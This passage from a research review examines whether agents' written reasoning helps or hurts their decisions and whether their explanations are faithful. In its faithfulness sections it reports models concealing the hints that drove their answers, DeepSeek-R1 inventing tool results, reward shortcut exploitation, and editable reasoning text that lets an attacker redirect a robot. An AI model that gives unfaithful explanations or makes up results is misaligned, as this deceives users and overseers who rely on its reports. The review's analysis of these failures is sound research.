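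The best weight on reasoning was 0.1 in Sokoban and 0.3 in WebShop, and with a weight of zero the WebShop policy eventually collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that shopping requires the model to keep improving how it searches for and compares products. All these policies wrote reasons, so the experiment shows that giving reasoning equal credit can lower their performance, but not whether an answer-only policy would have done better. *ResT* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that use software tools, giving more weight to tool names and arguments than to open-ended reasoning.

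How an algorithm averages over tokens also matters. If a policy writes 57 tokens of reasons and a three-token action, and the algorithm averages over all 60, the action supplies only 5 per cent of the terms. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, average the action and reasoning tokens separately, so longer reasons no longer dilute the action. Their method, FACTOR, improved success by 2.2 to 4.2 points on three tasks, with gains for all three seeds on each task. But their main baseline also averaged over each action separately, and most of the gain came from estimating which actions in an episode deserved credit, so the result provides little evidence on whether writing reasons reduces performance.

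Another option is to keep text out of reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to choose commands from a menu in ALFWorld, then taught a language model to write the same commands. The language model succeeded in 99.3 per cent of new games after 12.7 hours of processor time in total. Direct reinforcement learning on the same model's text reached 86.6 per cent after 17.3 hours. The first method also used a stronger model as a teacher. Its final model learned to write only commands, so a designer who wants justifications would still have to train the model to write them.

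Researchers can also estimate how much each part of the reasoning contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, a method for mathematical problems that stops partway through a chain of thought, samples several continuations and averages their rewards. If 40 per cent of the continuations sampled before a sentence succeed, and 60 per cent of those sampled after it do, the sentence gets a credit of 0.2. This rewards useful reasons without rewarding everything written around them, but it takes a lot of computation. For a 40-token justification with four continuations from each token, the model would write 160 extra continuations to train on a single heat warning.

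## When asking a language model for reasons helps or harms its choices

Policies trained with and without reasons end up with different weights. A simpler comparison keeps a trained language model's weights fixed and changes only its prompt, or switches its reasoning mode on or off. Any change in its choices then comes from the request for reasons, the text it generates or the extra computation. As in the locked-file study, though, an answer-only version trained on the task might do better.

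The amount of text varies widely between these experiments. A justification for a doctor or a forecaster might be one sentence. The thoughts that ReAct agents write between actions are often about as short, but they are meant to help the agent. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, can write thousands of tokens, and OpenAI hid this reasoning from users of its o1 model. Most experiments vary the thoughts or the long private reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence of how much performance a model loses when it adds a sentence for a reader.

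### Early evidence

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models. In the published results, asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning and 12.3 on mathematics. Outside mathematics, logic and symbolic reasoning, the average gain was less than one point. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, nearly all the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

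In the same year, Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning hurts models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They took candidate tasks from psychological studies in which people did worse after deliberating or putting things into words. In one task, a model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 23 points when it reasoned first. Reasoning also hurt models at matching faces and at learning categories with exceptions. On three other tasks where deliberation hurts people, reasoning did not consistently hurt models, so the human results only roughly predict when it will.

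*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two critiques from 2025 that offer possible reasons for the harm. One found that a chain of thought can hide signs that a model is making something up, and the other found that unnecessary or noisy steps can lower accuracy, particularly in less capable models.

Most of these tests score a single answer, whereas a bad thought can mislead an agent for many steps.

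### Opposite effects in a household and a shop

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran ReAct agents with and without their written thoughts. They used 55 tasks from each of three tests: ALFWorld, the household text game; WebShop, the simulated shop; and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. These are the explanation costs in percentage points, where a negative number means that writing thoughts helped:

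| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −7.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −10.9 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | −3.6 | −7.3 | −3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) | 5.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Average | −4.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

Without thoughts, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 83.6 to 76.4 per cent in ALFWorld but rose from 70.9 to 78.2 per cent in WebShop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's household tasks require planning and keeping track of events, whereas shopping consists of simpler decisions that need little deliberation.

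Each of Llama's changes amounts to four tasks out of 55. Even if the two versions had the same result on every other task, McNemar's test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The average performance losses across the four models aren't clearly different from zero either. Their margins of error are about 7 points for ALFWorld and 8 for WebShop, if we treat all the results as independent.

The WebShop result also conflicts with the original ReAct experiments, in which writing thoughts improved PaLM-540B's performance by about 10 points. If both results are right, the effect can't depend on the task alone. Newer models may no longer need to write thoughts to do WebShop's shopping tasks.

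### One sentence or a calculation

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, came closest to testing a short justification. They gave 20 language models choices between two gambles and asked for the choice alone, with one brief sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They measured how closely the choices matched those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For example, an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 has an expected payoff of 4,000, so this agent prefers it to a certain 3,500.

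Most conversational models (those without special training in mathematical reasoning) moved closer to this standard when they added a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since either kind of explanation made its choices less like the imaginary agent's. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking for mathematics may make conversational models wordier without making them more rational.

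The reasoning models changed less. Four of the seven were stable across all three prompts, and two changed only when they had to give a mathematical explanation. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the conversational models' pattern. For the other six, adding a one-sentence justification seems to have made little difference, which is the most direct evidence here that a model can give a short justification with almost no harm to performance.

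This evidence is still limited because it comes from only three pairs of gambles, and a small change on a chart does not establish equivalence. Agreement with the imaginary agent is also not the same as return. One pair offered a 33 per cent chance of 100 or a 34 per cent chance of 96, with expected payoffs of 33.00 and 32.64. Choosing the second loses about 1 per cent of the expected payoff, whereas choosing a certain 3,500 over the chance of 5,000 loses 12.5 per cent. Many careful people would also prefer the certain 3,500, and it would be odd to call that a mistake.

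Ge and colleagues did not separate the effect of explaining before a choice from that of explaining after it. Their prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a conversational model wrote the letter first, its explanation could not have influenced the choice, but the request for an explanation could have, because it was already in the input. Asking for a reason can therefore change a decision even if the model writes the reason afterward.

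### Keeping track or making a plan

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, provide a better test of whether thoughts help because they keep track of a changing situation. They ran four models on 134 ALFWorld games with four kinds of prompt. One asked for actions only, one for a plan at the start and nothing afterwards, and one for ReAct's usual thought about the next action at every step. ReflAct, their own method, asked the model at every step to reflect on its situation in relation to the goal. These are the success rates:

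| Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

Every model did better when it wrote something. But writing one plan at the start worked at least as well as writing ReAct's thoughts at every step. Such a plan can't include later events, so much of ReAct's benefit in these games may come from dividing the goal into parts rather than from updating a record of what has happened.

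The results were similar in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, except for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded 27.5 per cent of the time with ReAct, 14.7 per cent with one plan and 14.2 per cent with no thoughts. Kim and colleagues think that weaker models struggle to remember and follow a plan. Llama 3.1 8B also did worse when it only stated its situation or its goal than when it wrote ReAct's thoughts, so state tracking is at most part of why reasoning helps. In the locked-file study, too, most of Qwen3-8B's violations without reasoning concerned files that hadn't changed.

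How much thoughts help also seems to depend on what else is in the prompt. With thoughts, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded at ALFWorld about equally often in both studies, 81.3 per cent of the time for Kim and colleagues and 83.6 per cent for Zhou and colleagues. Without thoughts, it succeeded 53.7 and 76.4 per cent of the time respectively, a difference too large to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues gave the model one worked example, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave it several, and the extra examples may have shown it much of what it would otherwise have worked out in a thought. When Zhou and colleagues removed all the examples but kept the thoughts, the success rate fell to 10.9 per cent.

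### Models that already reason

If thoughts help by supplying reasoning that a model would otherwise skip, they should be redundant for a model that reasons privately before it answers. The results of Ge and colleagues fit this idea well, but those of Zhou and colleagues don't. Of the two reasoning models in their comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tests without ReAct's thoughts, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on all three. R1's losses were only two to four tasks per test and may be chance. Claude gained seven tasks in both WebShop and HotpotQA, so a second layer of reasoning may have hurt its performance.

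Żywot and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in different parts of one system. A Qwen3-8B orchestrator plans the work and gives subtasks to three helpers that search the web, run code and read files. Turning on reasoning only in the orchestrator raised accuracy from 12.7 to 23.0 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, and from 20 to 55 per cent on competition mathematics. Accuracy also rose on two other tests and fell by half a point, or one question in 200, on the fifth.

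Reasoning mattered most in the orchestrator, the part of the system that decided what to do next. When the orchestrator was already reasoning, turning on reasoning in the helpers too added at most 1.8 points on any test and lengthened the average response from 8.5 to 10.6 seconds.

### When text replaces observation

Reasoning can also do harm if an agent acts on what it wrote and neglects what it observed. Kim and colleagues tested this by stopping an ALFWorld game just after the agent opened a microwave to heat an apple. When the input contained no written thought, Llama 3.1 8B gave the heating action a high probability but also gave some probability to several others. A relevant thought further raised the probability of suitable actions. Two wrong or conflicting thoughts made unsuitable actions more likely, although the rest of the input was the same.

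Over all 134 games, thoughts made the model's next action much more predictable. Kim and colleagues measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ_a π(a | c) × log π(a | c),

where c is everything in the input, including any thought. H is 0 when one action is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. The average was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural ones, this is like going from about 3.4 equally likely actions to 1.3.

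Lower entropy after a thought doesn't mean that the choices are better, or even that the policy as a whole is less random. Suppose a model writes a thought in favor of heating the apple half the time and a thought in favor of throwing it away the other half, and always acts on what it wrote. The entropy after any thought is 0, but the two actions are still equally likely overall because the thought is random. Thoughts improved success on average in these games, but they also caused failures that the agent without thoughts avoided. In one game, an agent looking for a bar of soap put a soap bottle back in a cabinet, then wrote a thought that sent it back to search the same cabinet.

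#### Overthinking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They collected about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the fix had worked. It gave high scores to attempts in which the model kept planning without acting, issued several dependent commands without waiting for the results, or stopped without checking its work.

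Models with higher average overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. With each extra point, the share of bugs fixed was lower by about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and 16 for other models. But this is a correlation, and the models differ in other ways. Smaller models had higher scores and are also likely to be worse programmers. The score may also partly measure failure itself, since an agent that gives up early has probably not fixed the bug.

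An awkward interface may also contribute to both the overthinking and the failures. When o1 could call tools through a built-in function instead of describing the calls in text, it fixed 47.7 per cent of the bugs, up from 29.1 per cent, and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

Zhou and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored only 16.2 per cent in a test of calling tools with the right parameters, compared with 86.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. They inspected DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which suggest that it tended to invent results when real ones were not available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 86.5 per cent in thinking mode, so private reasoning doesn't have to lead to this mistake.

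Żywot and colleagues found three ways in which reasoning misled their orchestrator:

- It did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never ran the code tool.
- It searched for confirmation of a guess instead of for the answer.
- It concluded that an online document was out of reach without trying to retrieve it.

In each example, the same system succeeded without reasoning. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem and did not count how often each mistake happened. Reasoning also prevented mistakes. On one question about a video, the orchestrator without reasoning called a non-existent video tool 15 times and ran out of turns. With reasoning, it detected that the tool did not exist and found the answer with one web search. The higher accuracy with reasoning on four of the five tests suggests that reasoning prevented more mistakes than it caused.

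#### Deleting old reasoning

Old reasoning can draw an agent's attention away from observations long after the agent has acted on it. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried deleting it while an agent worked. After each step, their program split the latest reasoning into blocks and used another language model to measure how predictable each block was. It replaced the most predictable 80 per cent with a placeholder and kept every action and tool result. The agent still wrote new reasoning at each step, so the experiment tests the value of keeping reasoning, not of writing it.

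Average reward over 260 computer tasks rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent processed about a quarter fewer input tokens. But the gain came entirely from one of the four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Number | Reward with full history | Reward with pruned history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 |
| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 |

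Outside security, average reward fell by about 0.044. The pruned agent did better on 102 tasks and worse on 82, a split that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.16). The gain in security is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may have little to do with removing outdated reasoning. In a smaller experiment, deleting a random 5 per cent of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points out of 100, while deleting all of them raised it by 23.

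Wang and colleagues propose that old reasoning matters as long as it is the agent's only record of a conclusion. They tested this by restarting an office task from a saved point. The score stayed at 0.872 when they kept only the latest reasoning and fell to 0.760 when they deleted only the latest. In another test, where the agent had already saved the relevant code to a file, clearing its reasoning did not change the score, but the agent then wrote more than twice as much new reasoning. These tests cover only a few situations, but they suggest saving a conclusion somewhere permanent before deleting the reasoning behind it.

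### Length

The length of an agent's reasoning doesn't explain the pattern, and its content seems to matter at least as much. At high reasoning effort, o1 wrote more reasoning than at low effort, but it had a slightly lower overthinking score (2.43 against 2.77) and fixed more bugs (29.1 against 21.0 per cent). In the gambling study, one sentence often worked better than a mathematical explanation, even though the prompt asked for both to be brief.

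Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, varied length more directly by giving the same agent a short or a long reasoning allowance before each action. In the tests of memory, these were 128 and 1,024 tokens. They also trained a controller to choose between the two allowances at each step. All the success rates here are for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google:

| Test | Always short | Always long | Controller chooses |
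|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stored as key–value pairs | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory searched by similarity | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory kept as a summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

Always using the long reasoning allowance was better than always using the short one on four tests, equal on one and slightly worse on another. The long allowance was several times larger but never gained more than 5 points, so a lot of computation could be saved at the steps where long reasoning doesn't help.

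### Choosing when to reason

To train the controller, Yan and colleagues restored an agent to the same saved state twice, once with the short reasoning allowance and once with the long one, and let both copies finish the task under the same policy. The difference between the two outcomes shows the effect of longer reasoning at that one step, including any later repairs it avoided. Each copy ran only once, so the individual comparisons are noisy.

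The controller learns to predict these differences and chooses long reasoning if

Q + λG − p_O × O − p_H × H ≥ 0.

Q is the predicted gain in final quality, G is the predicted saving in total computation, and λ sets how much the saving counts. O and H measure pressure on the remaining budget, and p_O and p_H are their weights, which the controller learns. O is the share of the remaining budget that the extra reasoning would use, multiplied by the fraction of remaining decisions that come after this one. H is how far the budget left after the long allowance would fall below what the agent needs for short reasoning at every later decision.

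In the memory tests, the agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 decisions, enough for only eight long allowances. O is 896/8,192 × 19/20 ≈ 0.10 at the first decision, but 896/2,048 × 9/10 ≈ 0.39 when 2,048 tokens and ten decisions are left. The same predicted benefit could therefore justify long reasoning early in a task but not later, when the budget is tighter.

The controller did better than always using the long allowance on five of the six tests, but mostly by small amounts. Its largest lead, 6.5 points in similarity-searched memory, is based on 155 questions and has a margin of error of about 9 points if we treat the results as independent. The reduction in token use is clearer. In programming, the controller solved 93 of 126 problems with about half the tokens that the always-long agent used to solve 92.

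Other methods base the decision on different signals. Yan and colleagues describe three of them. ARES predicts how much effort a step needs to succeed, Certaindex adjusts computation according to the model's confidence, and Thinkless trains a model to choose between short and long reasoning. The prompt that asked for one plan at the start of an ALFWorld game is a simpler version of this idea that uses a fixed rule instead of a learned one.

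Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort, then kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This fixed 27.3 per cent of the bugs for $800. A single low-effort run fixed 21.0 per cent for $400, and running at high effort fixed 29.1 per cent for $1,400. The score therefore helps pick the better attempt, whether or not overthinking causes the failures.

These methods save computation by limiting the reasoning that a model does for its own use. An agent that skips long reasoning at an easy step can still write a one-sentence justification for a reader after it acts.

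## What a cheap explanation is worth

A one-sentence justification written after an action costs almost nothing, but it can't have helped to choose that action. Designers therefore seem to face a dilemma. If a separate model explains the policy's actions, the return is safe, but the explanations may have nothing to do with the decisions. If the action depends on the text, a reader may learn something real about the decision, but a wrong sentence can cause a wrong action. (TacitVLA, which hides its current text from the current movement, gains the safety and gives up the link.)

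Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Text written before an action can still leave out what determined the action, and a separate explainer can learn to describe a policy accurately without changing it.

### Tests of faithfulness

A justification is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the action. This is separate from whether the reason is good, since a policy can give an excellent reason that played no part in its action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an ideal in which the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning, rather than bypassing it.

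In a swapping test, researchers replace the text e with another text e′, keep the state s the same, and compare π(a | s, e) with π(a | s, e′). The locked-file study did this by giving models the reasoning they had written for a different starting state. A large change in the action probabilities shows that the policy uses the text, but not that the text is a complete account of the decision.

In a removal test, researchers delete or cut short the policy's written reasoning and then make the policy act. If the action changes, the cause may be the missing content, or merely that the policy acts differently without its full reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. When it should have stayed silent, the model spoke 23 per cent of the time with reasoning and 99 per cent with reasoning switched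 off. Deleting its reasoning would therefore reverse most of its decisions to stay silent, whatever the reasoning said. To separate the two possible causes, Mendi and Bent also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler.

A prediction test asks a person or another model to guess the action from the text. A sensible score is

P(correct guess | s, e) − P(correct guess | s),

because many actions are easy to guess from the situation alone. An explanation can also score well by naming the action outright, so the test is stricter if researchers mask any such statement.

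Swapping or removing a post-hoc explanation can't test it, because the policy has already acted. Researchers can change the policy's inputs instead. If the explanation for a heat alert cites a heat index of 107 °F, they can lower the index to 95 °F in the simulator, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the policy still issues the alert. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) uses a related method, comparing the inputs that drive a language model's decision with those its explanation emphasizes.

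### A robot that follows its own text

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran a swapping test on DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a short text before each chunk of ten movements. They used ten simulated tasks set on the same tabletop, so the camera image alone could not tell the robot which task to do. A program changed the names of objects, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". It could make this change in the instruction, in the robot's own text or in both. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts:

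| Instruction | Text before the movements | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects changed | 76.5% |
| Objects changed | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects changed | What the policy writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the policy was given the wrong instruction, supplying the correct text raised success by 47.8 points (95 per cent interval about 32 to 64), and all ten tasks improved. Nothing else in the input named the right goal, so the policy must use the text. But success was still 38 points below normal, and Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points before running the test. Apparently, either the wrong instruction also influenced the policy or the conflict between the two texts hurt its performance.

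The same link made wrong text harmful. Changing the objects named in the text lowered success by 20.8 points, even though the instruction was correct. In an earlier run, the loss was 19.3 points on these tasks but only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene or the usual form of the task revealed more of the goal. How much a policy relies on its text therefore depends partly on what other information it has about the goal.

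This is good evidence that the text can steer the robot. A person can use it to correct the robot, as in the embodied chain-of-thought experiments, and an attacker who can edit it can misdirect the robot. It is weaker evidence that the robot's stated reasons are faithful. The correct text names the object and the movement as well as describing the situation, and the experiment doesn't separate these parts, so a robot could follow the object names and ignore the reasons.

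### Reasoning moved between decisions

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, that moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another in which the agent had chosen a different direction, and made the model choose immediately.

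Over 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the action that belonged with the transplanted reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt. The averages stayed within these ranges whether about 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the reasoning was transplanted. The prompt always showed the true position, so reasoning about a different position often influenced the model's choice more than an accurate description of the current one.

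A single sentence could have a similar effect. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a claim that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time even at 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 per cent of cases. A model this easy to redirect will do well on a swapping test partly because it follows whatever text it is given.

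The researchers also checked when the model settled on an action, by interrupting 1,276 decisions at many points and forcing an answer. In the median case, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through the text. Where the text stated a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that point, typically about 500 tokens earlier. The sentence a reader would most naturally take as the reason for the decision may therefore come well after the decision.

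Text written after the choice has settled can still be useful. It may contain a check that could have changed the decision but didn't. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls such text "theater", but notes that a step can be correct even if it comes too late to affect the choice. Its training method uses signals from inside the model to discourage this text, and reduced it by 11 to 100 per cent across four domains.

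### What the text leaves out

A model's text can influence its action and still leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its text mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 such cases from reasoning models. The private reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of them, but the visible answer mentioned it in only 33 per cent. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. When a company hides the reasoning, users can read only the answer and would usually not learn about the hint.

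*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap, with large differences between model families. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. Both papers measured the gap by keyword search, and *Lie to Me* cautions that this method shows only the gap's direction and rough size.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider a fact it would otherwise have missed, and the text could then accurately report how that fact led to the answer. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect. These are fair objections to treating every omission as a false explanation. But a doctor would still want to know that a system recommended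 Patient A because a colleague had guessed Patient A, even if everything the system wrote about the vital signs was true.

### Explainers for a fixed policy

Writing before acting doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, which strengthens the case for a separate explainer. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to explain another agent's decisions without changing that agent. The explainer sees the situation but not the action. It earns more reward when its text makes the agent's real action easier to infer, according to a reward model trained on other language models' guesses.

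In battles from the video game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the right action from 76.4 per cent of the resulting explanations, compared with 58.2 per cent for an explainer that had only imitated good examples. When the researchers masked any explicit statement of the action, accuracy fell only to 74.3 per cent, so the explanations did more than name the action. On a set of mathematics questions, people predicted decisions from the text with 89.2 per cent accuracy, against 63.5 per cent for the best rival method tested. That test included only 45 people, who each read three samples.

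About a quarter of the StarCraft explanations still pointed to the wrong action. A designer could catch many of these by checking whether the action inferred from each explanation matches the one the agent took, and withholding the explanation if it doesn't. Some decisions would then have no explanation, but that is better than giving readers reasons for something the agent didn't do.

An explainer can predict a policy's actions correctly while being wrong about their causes. Rudin made this objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS. For example, an explainer might cite the heat index for every alert while the policy responds to humidity, which often rises with it. Changing one input at a time can expose that mistake, and a designer could also reward the explainer for passing this test.

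A designer can make a separate explanation match what the policy does and which inputs it responds to without reducing the policy's performance, so the first half of the dilemma is wrong about those two things. It is closer to right about intermediate reasoning. If the policy reached its decision through a series of steps, many different accounts of those steps might fit the same actions, and an outside explainer has little basis for choosing between them.

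### The price of faithful and legible text

Designers who want the policy to write its own reasons can also train it to write more faithful ones. This training may lower performance, and that drop is separate from any drop from writing reasons at all. To measure it, designers can compare two policies that both write reasons, only one of which was trained to make them more faithful.

The conversation study came closer to measuring how much performance a policy loses by writing explanations. Mendi and Bent scored policies by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives speaking and staying silent equal weight. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to decide directly scored 0.620, and the untrained model scored 0.536 when it reasoned. The rates they report imply 38 moments when the assistant should have spoken, of which the direct policy missed 3 and the reasoning policy missed 22.

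This wasn't a matched comparison, since only the direct policy had learned from the right answers. Reinforcement learning on the reasoning policy should have made the comparison fairer, but the score hardly moved, at 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions alone. Mendi and Bent also tried the reward

correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if finishing the reasoning gives a different decision from cutting it short. That policy scored 0.549, a difference within the variation between training runs. The bonus therefore had no detectable price, but it also brought no measurable gain in faithfulness. A model could earn it just by saving its conclusion for the last line.

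Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, did find a loss in performance. In their method, REMUL, a model writes its reasoning and an answer. A program cuts off the reasoning at 25, 50 and 75 per cent and gives each part to three other models, which continue it and give their own answers. The first model gets a reward each time another model reaches the same answer, right or wrong. A second stage then trains the model on correct answers but leaves the reasoning text out of the training loss.

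These are averages over four tests of reasoning. "Cites hint" is the share of hint-induced changes of answer that the model attributed to the hint:

| Training | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: cites hint | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: cites hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Agreement with other models only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
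| One reward for both | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Training for agreement alone made the models more faithful by this measure but lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 points. REMUL scored 1.0 and 1.6 points below the models trained only on correct answers and cited the hint 4.8 and 3.9 points more often. Sivakumaran and colleagues present REMUL's gain in accuracy over the original models as a way out of the trade-off, but the models trained only on correct answers are the fairer comparison because, like REMUL, they learned from the answers. The remaining loss of accuracy is small and uncertain. Three of the four tests had 250 questions or fewer, and the margin of error on a difference between two averages is about 4 points if we treat the results as independent.

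Rewarding agreement may improve legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) more than faithfulness. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures legibility partly by whether a weaker model can successfully continue a half-finished text, and also by the text's length, repetition and changes of direction. A persuasive rationalization could score well on all of these. REMUL's reasoning became shorter and more direct, and raters found it clearer. If those gains hold up, they might justify losing a point of accuracy.

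Other attempts gave mixed results. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), training vision-language models for accuracy often made their reasoning less faithful. The models exploited shortcuts when they were rewarded only for correct answers with consistent reasoning. Admoni reports that faithfulness is largely unrelated to accuracy and that training on preferred explanations can improve faithfulness without lowering task performance, but the doctoral summary gives no figures. All these experiments scored single answers or decisions, so the loss in return over a long episode could be larger or smaller.

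### When a person makes the decision

A policy that loses some return by explaining itself may still be worth using if the explanations help people catch its mistakes. Suppose a forecaster reviews every heat alert the policy proposes. The policy proposes n_b bad alerts and n_g good ones in a season, and each wrong decision by the forecaster costs h hospitalizations. If explanations raise the share of bad alerts the forecaster rejects by Δ_b, and the share of good ones by Δ_g, the benefit is

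B = h × (n_b × Δ_b − n_g × Δ_g).

Writing explanations is worthwhile if the benefit B is larger than C, the loss from writing them. With h = 2, 4 bad alerts and 16 good ones, rejecting 50 per cent of the bad alerts instead of 25 per cent prevents 2 hospitalizations. If the explanations also make the forecaster reject an additional 5 per cent of the good alerts, the benefit falls to 0.4.

Persuasive text can look better than honest text on this measure. If it makes the forecaster reject 10 per cent fewer alerts of both kinds, B is 2 × (−0.4 + 1.6) = 2.4, because most of the alerts were good. If the policy later gets worse and proposes 12 bad alerts and 8 good ones, the same text causes a loss of 0.8. Good performance with a reliable policy therefore doesn't show that people can tell when to overrule it.

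#### Liking text and using it

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested whether people could use an explanation to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do. Each of 231 people received a description of the car's policy as a decision tree, a program, a paragraph or a simplified, indented text. All four descriptions were complete and accurate, so none was more faithful than the others.

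Out of four questions about the car's next moves, people who saw the tree answered about 1.1 more correctly than those who read the paragraph, and 1.3 more than those who read the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The less computing experience people had, the better the simplified text did relative to the tree, so the best format partly depends on the reader. A sentence about a single action might be easier to use than a description of a whole policy. Still, surveys of which explanations people prefer, including the one for Rule-Bottleneck RL, can't show that the explanations help anyone understand the system.

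#### Working as a team

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played a cooking game with a trained agent. Some saw or heard messages such as "I want to put onion in pot". Teams with these messages averaged 114 points, and teams without them averaged 125 (p = 0.136).

The 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so the trial doesn't show that explanations make no difference. Fernandes and Sardinha say that it was too small. Scores rose faster from session to session with spoken messages than without messages, but this could also be chance. Several people who had text on the screen didn't notice it until later sessions. The messages gave the agent's next action but no reason for it, so the trial is weak evidence about justifications.

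#### The combined evidence

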